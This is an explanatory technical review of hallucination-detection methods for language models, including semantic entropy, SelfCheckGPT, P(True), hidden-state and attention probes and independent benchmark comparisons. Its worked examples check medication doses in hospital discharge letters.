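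Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, illustrate the pattern with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability because many training texts mention him. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally probable, so each new sample may name a different one. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, measured this on trivia questions by sampling ten answers to each. The ten answers had 1.89 different meanings on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong.

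### Why wording has to come out first

The usual measure of disagreement is entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of answer i. Entropy is 0 if one answer is certain and ln n if n answers are equally likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

If ten drafts all give the same dose in different words, and the software treats each wording as a separate answer, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the same as for ten different doses. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94. Counting the first two answers as one lowers it to 0.33, which better reflects how little doubt there is. Kuhn and colleagues call this entropy over meanings semantic entropy.

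### Semantic entropy step by step

The method became widely used after Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested a revised version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). The method has four steps.

First, the software sends the model the same input several times. Farquhar and colleagues generate ten answers at temperature 1. Drafts never vary at temperature 0, so a hospital that writes its letters at that setting has to generate these samples separately.

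Second, it groups answers that entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "Prednisolone 5 mg daily" and "5 mg of prednisolone once a day" go in one group. "She takes prednisolone" goes in another because it follows from both answers but entails neither. A language model checks each pair of answers alongside the question, since a one-word answer such as "Paris" is not a claim on its own.

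Third, it adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and fourth, it computes the entropy over the groups:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x) over all answers s in group c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x) over all groups c

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which penalises long answers. Five tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give 0.33, while ten give 0.11. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the log-probabilities over the tokens, then rescale the groups' probabilities so that they add up to 1. They concede that the averaging has little theoretical justification. If the supplier doesn't reveal token probabilities, the hospital can use each group's share of the samples instead. This "discrete" version performed about as well in their tests.

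For example, a patient is going home on 10 mg of prednisolone, a steroid, but the notes don't mention the dose. Ten samples of the line give these results:

| Dose | Samples | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 10 mg | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 50 mg | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.5 nats, the system would flag the line. Simply taking the most common answer would give the wrong dose.

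If all ten samples gave the same wrong dose of 5 mg, the entropy would be −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same as if all ten were right. A safety gate that relied on this method alone would therefore let through any error repeated in every sample, although *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a clinical review, calls the method "readily usable as a safety gate".

The grouping step can also go wrong. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their entailment model's judgements by hand, about 93% to 96% were correct, depending on the dataset. In one case from the *Nature* study, the software raised a false alarm because it put answers dating a television service's launch to 1998 and to 1 October 1998 in separate groups. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the Oxford group behind the study, describes the opposite mistake, in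 which the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames.

Doses pose similar problems, since "5 mg twice a day" and "10 mg once a day" add up to the same amount but are different instructions. A small program that compares the drug, number, unit and frequency would probably be safer here than an entailment model or a comparison of sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers by embedding so that the method works across languages, but "5 mg" and "50 mg" could have similar embeddings.

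### The 2024 study in *Nature*

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school maths, with 400 test questions from each. A further sample at temperature 0.1 served as the model's actual answer, and GPT-4 judged whether it matched the reference answer. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset:

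| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.687 |

P(True) is the probability the model assigns to its best answer being true after it is shown its own sampled answers. The classifier was trained on answers labelled right or wrong, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needs no labelled errors, which is an advantage when a hospital's patients change.

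With a score of 0.790, the method still ranked about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer in the wrong order. The wrong answers included consistent errors, so the method is presumably better at finding errors that vary between repeated answers.

The study is limited evidence about discharge letters for two reasons. First, the team withheld the passages containing the answers, because with them the models made too few mistakes to study. A model writing discharge letters does receive notes, and it may make different mistakes when it misreads them. Second, the models date from 2023, and P(True) improved with model size. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, later found a similar pattern on the maths questions. With LLaMA 2, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.469, against 0.849 for discrete semantic entropy with five samples. With a newer, larger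 Mistral model, the figures were 0.843 and 0.866.

### Long texts, one claim at a time

Two drafts of a letter can agree on some claims and differ on others. Resampling the letter sentence by sentence doesn't help much, because one draft may mention the diagnosis where another lists the drugs. In the *Nature* study's version for long texts, a language model splits the text into single claims. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer, and the original model answers each question three times. For each question, the software computes the semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim, then averages the results over the six questions.

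The method was tested on biographies GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little detailed coverage. Of the 150 claims, 45 were false. The method had a higher AUROC than an adapted P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, though the test was small.

Most of the method's mistakes came from questions that missed the point of a claim, and averaging entropy across questions can make this worse. Suppose only one of six questions asks for the prednisolone dose. The original claim is 5 mg and the new answers are 5 mg, 10 mg and 50 mg, which gives an entropy of 1.04 nats. If the answers to the other five questions are unanimous, the average entropy is only 0.17 nats, and the system may not flag the claim. Using the highest entropy instead would flag it but also raise more false alarms.

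### How SelfCheckGPT differs

Semantic entropy scores the question, so a letter with 5 mg and a letter with 50 mg get the same score. SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of the particular letter that the doctor will see. It takes one main answer, draws N more samples, and asks how many of them support the sentence:

S = (1/N) Σ xₙ

Here xₙ is 0 if sample n supports the sentence and 1 if it doesn't. With the ten prednisolone samples, a letter that gives 5 mg scores 0.4, and a letter that gives 50 mg scores 0.9. These scores are more useful to a doctor because the outlying dose gets the stronger warning. But if the letter and all ten samples give the same wrong dose, the score is 0, so SelfCheckGPT misses consistent errors too.

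Manakul and colleagues tested five ways to compare a sentence with the samples, using 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, with 20 samples for each. Human annotators found something false in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, out of 100. Unlike AUROC, this measure depends on how common errors are. The harder task was to find completely invented sentences after excluding passages that were invented throughout.

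| Method | False sentences | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment model | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, asking a language model | 93.4 | 53.2 |

If only 2% of dose lines were wrong, guessing would score about 2, so these results don't show how many alarms would be real in a hospital. The team also replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of each person's real Wikipedia article. That raised the best score on the harder task from 53.2 to 65.3, which suggests that a good source document helps more than extra samples.

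A sentence can be right about the drug and wrong about the dose. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) therefore breaks text into triples, such as (patient, prednisolone dose, 5 mg), and checks each one. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to single claims by sorting 25 samples into those that support the claim, contradict it or do neither. A weakness of this method is that the entropy is 0 when all 25 samples contradict the claim, because they form a single group. SelfCheckGPT would give the same claim the highest possible hallucination score.

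### Choosing the temperature

Temperature changes the entropy even when the model and the notes stay the same. With the bisoprolol probabilities from the first section, the entropy is 0.68 nats at temperature 0.5, 1.13 at temperature 1 and 1.32 at temperature 2. A threshold chosen at one temperature is therefore wrong at another.

Kuhn and colleagues had the best results on trivia questions at a temperature of 0.5, which they attribute to a balance between varied and accurate answers. In later tests, no single temperature was best everywhere. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), the AUROC of semantic entropy for a small Llama model on trivia questions was 0.816 at temperature 0.6, 0.826 at 0.8 and 0.821 at 1.0, while that of SelfCheckGPT rose from 0.842 to 0.874 over the same range. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures generally left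 fewer questions on which all the samples agreed, but they didn't consistently improve the AUROC, because some of the added variation was unrelated to hallucination.

Raising the temperature does not remove consistent errors. *HACK* (2025) found hallucinations with low semantic entropy at temperature 1, and even more at 0.5. A hospital can test a few temperatures on its own records, choose one, and set the detection threshold for it.

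Token probabilities can also be misleading. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) points out that common interfaces report them as if the temperature were 1, whatever temperature was used to generate the text. Samples drawn at 0.5 would then come with probabilities from a different distribution than the one they were drawn from.

### How many samples, and what they cost

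Drawing few samples saves money but can miss rare answers. If the model gives a different dose 5% of the time, the chance that ten samples all miss it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, show that discrete semantic entropy is therefore too low on average at the usual sample sizes. Their correction borrows from ecologists, who estimate how many species they haven't yet seen from how many they have seen exactly once. One of its ingredients is

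estimated number of meanings = kn / (n − f₁)

where n is the number of samples, k is the number of meanings seen, and f₁ is the number seen once. For the prednisolone line this gives 3 × 10 / (10 − 1), or about 3.3 meanings. The matching correction raises the entropy from 0.90 to about 1.06. On biomedical questions, the full method cut the mean squared error from between 1.6 and 2.0 to between 0.7 and 0.8, taking the entropy from 100 samples as the true value. It can't help when all ten samples agree, because k is then 1, f₁ is 0 and the entropy stays at 0. No correction is perfect, since, as *SENECA* (2026) notes, unbiased estimators of this kind of entropy do not exist in general.

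Each sample takes about as much computation as the original answer, and the software also has to compare the samples. Ten answers can require up to 45 comparisons, but far fewer are enough when most answers agree. OATML recommends about five samples and estimates that the whole process takes roughly ten times the computation of a single answer. The version for long texts takes much more. A letter with 20 claims needs 20 × 6 × 3 = 360 extra answers, or 720,000 a month for a hospital that discharges 2,000 patients a month. Checking only the doses in a letter that lists five drugs would take 25 short answers, with five samples per drug.

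Ciosek and colleagues reduce computation by drawing more samples only when the result is still unclear. Their estimator relies on a meaning being at least as probable as all the wordings already seen for it combined. If the first sample has a probability of 0.95, all other meanings together have at most 0.05, and the software can stop. On average, the method needed 59% as many samples to reach the same AUROC. It requires token probabilities and some example questions, and it will stop early even when the model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer.

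Other methods avoid most of the sampling. *Decoding Memories* (2025) reuses text that recurs across samples, which saves more at low temperatures. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from hidden states. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding* (Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) generates only two answers. While the model writes the second, the software blocks any word that would repeat the first and records how hard it is to steer the model away. Asked for the capital of France, the model kept returning to "Paris", at one point as "Par-ee". Asked which US state was the last to reintroduce alcohol after Prohibition, it switched from Mississippi to Utah after two blocked words. A second model, trained on labelled trivia answers, turns these records into a risk score. This approach takes less computation,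 but it reintroduces the danger that the training questions differ from the hospital's.

### Questions with more than one right answer

Disagreement proves that something is wrong only when the answers exclude each other. Suppose a doctor asks which antibiotic would suit a urinary infection, and five samples name nitrofurantoin and five name trimethoprim. The entropy is 0.69 nats, although both drugs may be reasonable. Some of McCabe and colleagues' test questions have hundreds of acceptable answers, so ten correct samples could all differ. Similarly, a monitor that treats any difference between a robot's planned movements as a sign of failure can raise a false alarm when the robot can pass a chair on either side.

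A reasoning task may have one right answer but many valid ways to reach it. One sample might calculate a child's dose by multiplying 15 mg/kg by 12 kg, and another by adding 15 × 10 and 15 × 2. Software that compared the full texts could put these samples in different groups, so it should compare only the final answer, 180 mg. This works well for simple sums. With five samples, Ciosek and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.87 for discrete semantic entropy on the maths questions, against 0.69 to 0.78 on the other datasets.

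However, comparing only final answers misses errors in the steps that led to them. A model can reach the right dose through two mistakes that cancel out, and the same mistakes may produce a wrong dose for the next patient. Many tasks also have no single right answer to compare. Sound treatment plans may use different drugs in a different order, and ten identical plans may all overlook the same allergy. To check such plans, a hospital could repeatedly ask the model narrower questions that have one right answer, such as whether the patient is allergic to penicillin.

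## Detecting hallucinations from stated confidence and internal signals

Sampling an answer ten times multiplies the computation required, and comparing the samples doesn't expose the error if all ten contain the same wrong dose. Some detectors need only one answer, and use numbers that the model computes while generating it or ask the model to rate it afterwards.

### Three signals from one model

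Token probabilities are the signal that takes the least computation to obtain. In the bisoprolol letter, the model gave 5 mg a probability of 0.55, which should prompt a check. But a low probability may only reflect a choice between synonyms, such as "restarted" and "resumed". A high probability can also mislead, since the model may give the adult dose of paracetamol a probability close to 1 in a letter about a child.

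Stated confidence is what a model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "90% sure". A hospital can get it from any supplier's model because it requires no access to the model's internal signals. However, the model generates "90%" token by token, like any other text, so the figure may not match how often the model is right.

Hidden states are the third signal. Many suppliers don't share them, so a hospital may have to run the model itself.

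*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) explains how the signals are related. The model computes token probabilities from its last hidden state, and the tokens it draws determine what the answer means. Each step loses information. For example, if "cat", "ball" and "car" have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, adding 10 to all three leaves their probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities aren't enough to recover the original scores. In principle, hidden states therefore contain at least as much evidence of an error as the probabilities or the text.

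Token probabilities and hidden states add modest evidence beyond the meanings of sampled answers. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answers to trivia questions were right. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, a classifier that used only the meanings of sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.871. Adding token probabilities raised this to 0.884, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.908. For a Llama model of similar size, the two together raised the AUROC by only 0.017. Hidden states helped most with confident errors, the most dangerous kind, but every signal became weaker as the model's confidence rose.

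### Asking a model whether its answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True), the best-known way to get a confidence score from a model. The model first answers a question. A new prompt then repeats the question and the proposed answer, followed by the options (A) true and (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option A, so software can read it without generating more text.

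The team at the AI company Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Judging their own answers was harder. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it became reasonably calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers overall. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers.

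Two findings matter for safety. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than from larger ones, so a model's own mistakes may be among the hardest for it to recognise. When the researchers replaced the last option of a question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell because the model chose that option too rarely. A hospital that adds "dose not stated in the notes" to a list of possible doses should check whether its model also chooses that option too rarely.

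### Calibration after later training

Those results are for models that had only been pretrained. Reinforcement learning from human feedback shifts probability towards whatever earns the most reward, and a model that Kadavath and colleagues trained this way looked badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. For example, if the model gives "true" a probability of 0.99 at temperature 1, the scores of the two options differ by ln 99, or about 4.6. Dividing by 2.5 leaves a difference of 1.84, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86.

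This correction lowers every high P(True) but keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. No temperature will fix a model that gives its wrong answers higher confidence than its right ones. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature change can't undo. That warning matters more now that developers use such training heavily to produce reasoning models.

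P(True) doesn't work well with all newer models. Liu and colleagues tested it on three sets of reasoning questions. Its AUROC was 0.39 to 0.51 with Llama-3.2-3B, no better than guessing, and 0.68 to 0.73 with the larger Qwen-2.5-7B. Both models are small, so these results are weak evidence about the leading products of 2026. *LLM Hallucination Detection and Interpretability*, an overview by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, warns that gaps in calibration persist and that confident wrong answers are especially dangerous in critical uses, but it reports no measurements.

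A hospital can measure how well its model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose it asks the model for a confidence percentage with each of 200 dose lines. The model writes 90% on 100 lines, of which 75 are right, and 60% on the other 100, of which 55 are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the average calibration error is 10 points. The hospital should also check that the percentages vary, because a model that writes 95% beside every dose doesn't help doctors decide which ones to check.

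### How to train a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. Suppose a hospital wants a probe to detect wrong doses. It has the model write several thousand dose lines and records the hidden state at the last token of each dose, usually from one chosen layer. A pharmacist then compares each line with the drug chart and labels it 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. This labelling takes the most effort. If 2% of lines are wrong, 2,000 checked lines contain only 40 errors to learn from.

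The simplest probe is logistic regression, which computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the line is wrong. For example, if h = (2, −1), w = (0.8, −0.5) and b = −1, the sum in the exponent is 1.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.1, and p is about 0.75. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the penalty, which is −ln p for wrong lines and −ln(1 − p) for right ones. In the example, the penalty is 0.29 if the line is wrong and 1.39 if it is right.

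With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the probe has more weights than the hospital has labelled lines, so it could memorise those lines. Developers therefore add a penalty for large weights and test the probe on patients who were not in its training data. The hospital then chooses a threshold for p, as with any other detector. Running the probe takes one multiplication per weight, a negligible amount of computation compared with generating the line.

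Kadavath and colleagues trained a related classifier to predict whether a model could answer a question before it wrote anything. They called the classifier's output P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, and if 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "know" and 10 labelled "don't know". Unlike an ordinary probe, this classifier was trained together with the whole model. It had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and did less well on most other kinds of task. Lucky guesses can distort such labels. For example, a model that picks numbers from 1 to 100 at random will be right about three times in four when asked for one that is not prime.

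### Probes for semantic entropy and invented names

*Semantic Entropy Probes* removes the need for a pharmacist to label the training data. The developer samples several answers from the model to each training question, computes their semantic entropy, and labels the question "high" or "low". A logistic regression then learns to predict the label from the model's hidden state. In use, the probe estimates the probability that the entropy is high without further sampling, and it can do so from the prompt alone. But because errors the model repeats consistently have low entropy, the probe learns to treat them as safe.

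Long texts need a label for each claim or name. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a dataset labeled this way. A model writes long answers about general topics, celebrities, publications and court cases. A language model with web search then finds and checks the names and other specific details in each answer, and the results become labels for the matching tokens. If the checking model makes a mistake, the label is wrong. A web search also can't confirm a patient's dose, so a hospital would have to check answers against its own records instead.

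*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tests probes that score tokens as the model writes them. On long factual texts and health answers, simple linear probes had an AUROC above 0.85, and probes trained together with small additions to the model's layers reached more than 0.89. A detector based on entropy reached about 0.74 at best. The method doesn't seem to need a huge dataset, since probes trained with these additions on three further models reached 0.87 to 0.90 using only 2,000 labelled texts each.

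The best probes caught about two-thirds of the invented names at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the genuine ones. If a set of letters contained 1,000 names of drugs, doctors and clinics, 50 of them invented, the probe would flag about 33 of the invented names and 95 genuine ones, so about one in four flagged names would be invented. That may be acceptable if a flag only triggers an automatic lookup.

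### Reading attention patterns

In each layer of a model, several components called attention heads set how much weight the earlier tokens get. Each head has its own set of weights. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far each head's weights are from an even spread:

D = ln T − H

T is the number of tokens that the head can attend to, and H is the entropy of its weights. With four tokens and equal weights, H is ln 4, or about 1.39, and D is 0. If the weights are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, H is 0.59 and D is 1.39 − 0.59 = 0.80. The software averages D over the tokens of the answer, which gives one number per head. A logistic regression trained on answers labelled right or wrong then uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is right.

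Across three small models, the attention probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.85 on trivia questions and 0.78 to 0.80 on questions that require combining several facts. On school maths it ranged from 0.77 for a Llama model to 0.95 for a Qwen model. On the questions that combine facts, van Dijk compares the probe's 0.78 on Mistral-7B with 0.70 for semantic entropy, a figure taken from another paper. This comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question, whereas semantic entropy used no labels. On trivia questions, a probe on hidden states did slightly better than the attention probe, with 0.850 against 0.835.

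The most extreme concentrations of attention were more common in wrong answers than in right ones, although one might expect a model that is guessing to spread its attention evenly. The model may have focused on a misleading word. Van Dijk also reports that names made up 73% of the words with the most concentrated attention, only slightly more than their share of all the words examined, which was about two-thirds.

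### Treating each next token as a classification

Liu and colleagues use no labels. They apply two detectors for unfamiliar images to a language model's choice of token. Such detectors test whether a classifier's choice of class is well supported, and the last step of a language model is a classifier with one class for each token in the vocabulary, more than 100,000 of them in Llama-3.2-3B. The model stores a weight vector w for every token. The token's score is w · z, where z is the last hidden state, plus a constant b in some models.

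The closeness score measures how well the hidden state lines up with the weight vector of the highest-scoring token, c:

closeness = w_c · (z − μ) / |z − μ|

The boundary score measures how far the hidden state would have to move before a rival token, r, scored as high as c:

distance to r = |(w_c − w_r) · z + b_c − b_r| / |w_c − w_r|

The software divides this distance by |z − μ| and averages the result over the k highest-scoring rivals. A low value of either score suggests an error.

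The term μ should be the average hidden state over the training data. Since that is impractical to compute, Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the token scores are as equal as possible. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has no constants b, this is the origin. The substitute worked better than an average over a sample of training questions, with an AUROC of 0.661 against 0.628.

For example, suppose a model has only two dose tokens, "5" with the weight vector (2, 0) and "2.5" with (0, 2), and μ is the origin:

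| Hidden state | Score of "5" | Score of "2.5" | Probability of "5" | Closeness | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| (4, 3) | 8 | 6 | 0.88 | 1.6 | 0.14 |
| (8, 6) | 16 | 12 | 0.98 | 1.6 | 0.14 |

The hidden state (8, 6) points in the same direction as (4, 3) but is twice as long. The extra length makes the model look more certain but does not change the two geometric scores.

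To score a whole answer, the software averages over its tokens. Liu and colleagues tested this on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions such as where a revolving door would also serve as a security measure (a bank). They also used two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and AQuA, which require several steps of reasoning. The table gives the AUROCs:

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B: CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Qwen-2.5-7B: CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
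|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Semantic entropy, three samples | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| Best of ten existing methods | 0.660 | 0.743 | 0.729 | 0.680 | 0.762 | 0.742 |
| Closeness | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| Boundary score | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

The boundary score beat the best existing method by 0.01 to 0.045 in AUROC, which means it ranked one to four or five more pairs correctly out of every 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. AQuA has only 254 test questions, so chance alone could change an AUROC by about 0.03, although testing all detectors on the same answers cancels some of that error. With Qwen-3-32B, a larger model, the boundary score beat three methods based on token probabilities by 0.04 to 0.07, but closeness did slightly worse than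 perplexity on GSM8K.

The gains are small, but the boundary score increased the time per token only from 31.9 to 32.7 milliseconds and needed no training, apart from a few labelled questions to choose k. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long. In a longer text such as a discharge letter, averaging the score over all tokens hides a single bad one. If 99 tokens have a boundary score of 0.71 and the dose has 0.14, the average is still 0.70. The hospital would do better to score the dose tokens separately.

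### Asking a model to review its answer

If a model can detect some of its own errors, it might also correct them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had a model answer a question, asked it to review the answer and describe any problems, and then asked the question again with that feedback. Accuracy fell on nearly every test:

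| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

Earlier studies had reported gains because their software used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a review could never spoil a right answer. Under that rule, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on GSM8K. Without it, a review helps only if

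(1 − a) × r > a × s

where a is the accuracy before the review, r is the share of wrong answers that the review puts right, and s is the share of right answers that it spoils. At an accuracy of 95.5%, r has to be more than 21 times as large as s. If 98% of dose lines are right, it has to be more than 49 times as large. Reviews therefore become riskier as the first drafts improve.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the negative result and argues that self-correction works at temperature 0 with a prompt that doesn't suggest the answer is wrong. However, Huang and colleagues had tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature 0, with a prompt stating that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect", and both models still lost accuracy. The 2024 paper reports results for four models on six datasets without error bars, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

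Reasoning models can check and revise their steps before giving an answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' chains of reasoning and found that the models could often recover, even those that developers had not trained as reasoning models. This is good evidence that a model can notice some mistakes as it writes, but weaker evidence that it can notice its own, which are steps it considered likely. The experiments also concerned maths, where a model can redo a calculation, whereas redoing the bisoprolol line won't produce the right dose because the notes don't contain it.

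Fraunhofer IKS cautions that chains of reasoning can be biased or reinforce themselves, and suggests having several models debate an answer before a judge. Huang and colleagues compared a debate between three copies of an early ChatGPT model with a majority vote. With nine responses each, the debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and the vote scored 88.2%. A debate between different models might do better, but it should have to outperform a vote that uses the same amount of compute.

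Given these results, a hospital should not let a review overwrite the draft automatically. If the review changes a dose, the system can show both versions to the doctor. A harmful change then takes some of the doctor's time but doesn't put a wrong dose in the letter.

### Truth or a correlate of it

A high AUROC shows that a probe's signal correlates with the model's errors, but the signal may reflect something other than falsehood, such as the difficulty of the question. Kadavath and colleagues raised this possibility about P(IK) and compared two models of similar ability with different training data. The classifiers were somewhat better at predicting their own model's success than the other model's, which suggests that they had learned something specific to each model. The effect was small, however, so much of the signal could be general difficulty.

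Van Dijk's results support the same conclusion. A probe that used attention patterns from the question alone had an AUROC of 0.77 on trivia questions. The model had not yet written anything, so the probe can't have been detecting a false answer. Including the answer raised the AUROC to 0.87. Simple explanations such as answer length did not account for the result. But removing the 50 most influential attention heads from the probe did not reduce its performance, and no single head was selected across all three models. Van Dijk concludes that the signal predicts errors but does not explain them.

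The difference matters when conditions change. A dose probe that has learned to associate errors with rarely prescribed drugs would flag a correct dose of a rare drug and pass an incorrect 5 mg dose of bisoprolol. To test for this, the hospital could take notes that state the dose, run the model over one letter with the right dose and one with a wrong dose, and compare the probe's scores. A probe that responds only to the drug would score both letters about the same.

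Even a probe that passes this test can only check the letter against what the model has learned or read. If a nurse types 5 mg instead of 1.25 mg in the notes and the model copies the error, the hidden states may look just like those for a correctly copied dose.

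## How hallucination detectors perform in independent comparisons

Most of the detector scores given so far come from the teams that invented the detectors. Each team chose its own models, questions and way of judging answers, so a gap between two published AUROCs may reflect those choices rather than the detectors. Distribution shift can also affect a detector, not only the drafting model. For example, a probe trained on dose lines for adults may fail on the children's ward, where the drafting model most needs checking.

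### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removed many of these differences by running 16 detectors on the same answers. The answers came mainly from four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen3. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared each answer with reference answers and labelled it correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The scores exclude abstentions. Detectors that need training learned from 60% of each of the 17 datasets, and the team tested every detector on a separate 20%.

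The table gives the average AUROC of the detectors with each kind of access, as a range across the four models. The last column gives the range for the best single detector on each model.

| Task | Text only | Token probabilities | Internal states | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.62–0.70 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.58–0.66 | 0.58–0.67 | 0.59–0.66 | 0.70–0.84 |
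| Summaries | 0.55–0.61 | 0.54–0.58 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.67–0.70 |
| Maths | 0.62–0.74 | 0.67–0.76 | 0.68–0.74 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Science | 0.58–0.63 | 0.58–0.68 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.79–0.81 |
| Computer code | 0.57–0.63 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.57–0.66 | 0.64–0.77 |
| Calls to software tools | 0.63–0.66 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Questions in many languages | 0.56–0.69 | 0.56–0.73 | 0.62–0.68 | 0.72–0.80 |

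Summarization is the task closest to writing discharge letters. Given a right and a wrong summary, even the best detector ranked them in the wrong order about a third of the time. The last column is also optimistic, because it shows whichever detector scored highest on the test itself. The team repeated the test on seven datasets with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The best detector scored between 0.77 and 0.87, so using a larger model did not change the results much.

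Li and colleagues conclude that no kind of detector performs best in every case. On the smallest Llama model, the average scores across all datasets were 0.661 for detectors that use only text, 0.665 for those that use token probabilities and 0.659 for those that use internal states. Asking a model to state its confidence usually worked less well than comparing several of its answers.

Access to internal states raises the best achievable score but does not guarantee a good one. SAPLMA, a small neural network that reads hidden states, averaged 0.73 to 0.78 across the four models, while CCS, which also reads hidden states, averaged only 0.57 to 0.60. SAPLMA was trained on answers labelled right or wrong, whereas CCS used such labels only to decide which end of its scale meant "wrong", so much of SAPLMA's advantage may come from the labels rather than from access to internal states. Labels do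 not guarantee a good score either. The ICR Probe, which tracks how hidden states change between layers, was also trained on labels and averaged about 0.6.

The third conclusion is that computing a score usually takes little time, but collecting the evidence for it can take a lot. For 100 examples on the smallest Llama model, perplexity took 4.5 seconds, asking the model for a confidence figure took 11, and asking it to judge its own answer took 174. Most detectors that compare repeated answers took between 434 and 444 seconds, because each example needed five more answers. The extra time helped little on question answering but more on reasoning and code.

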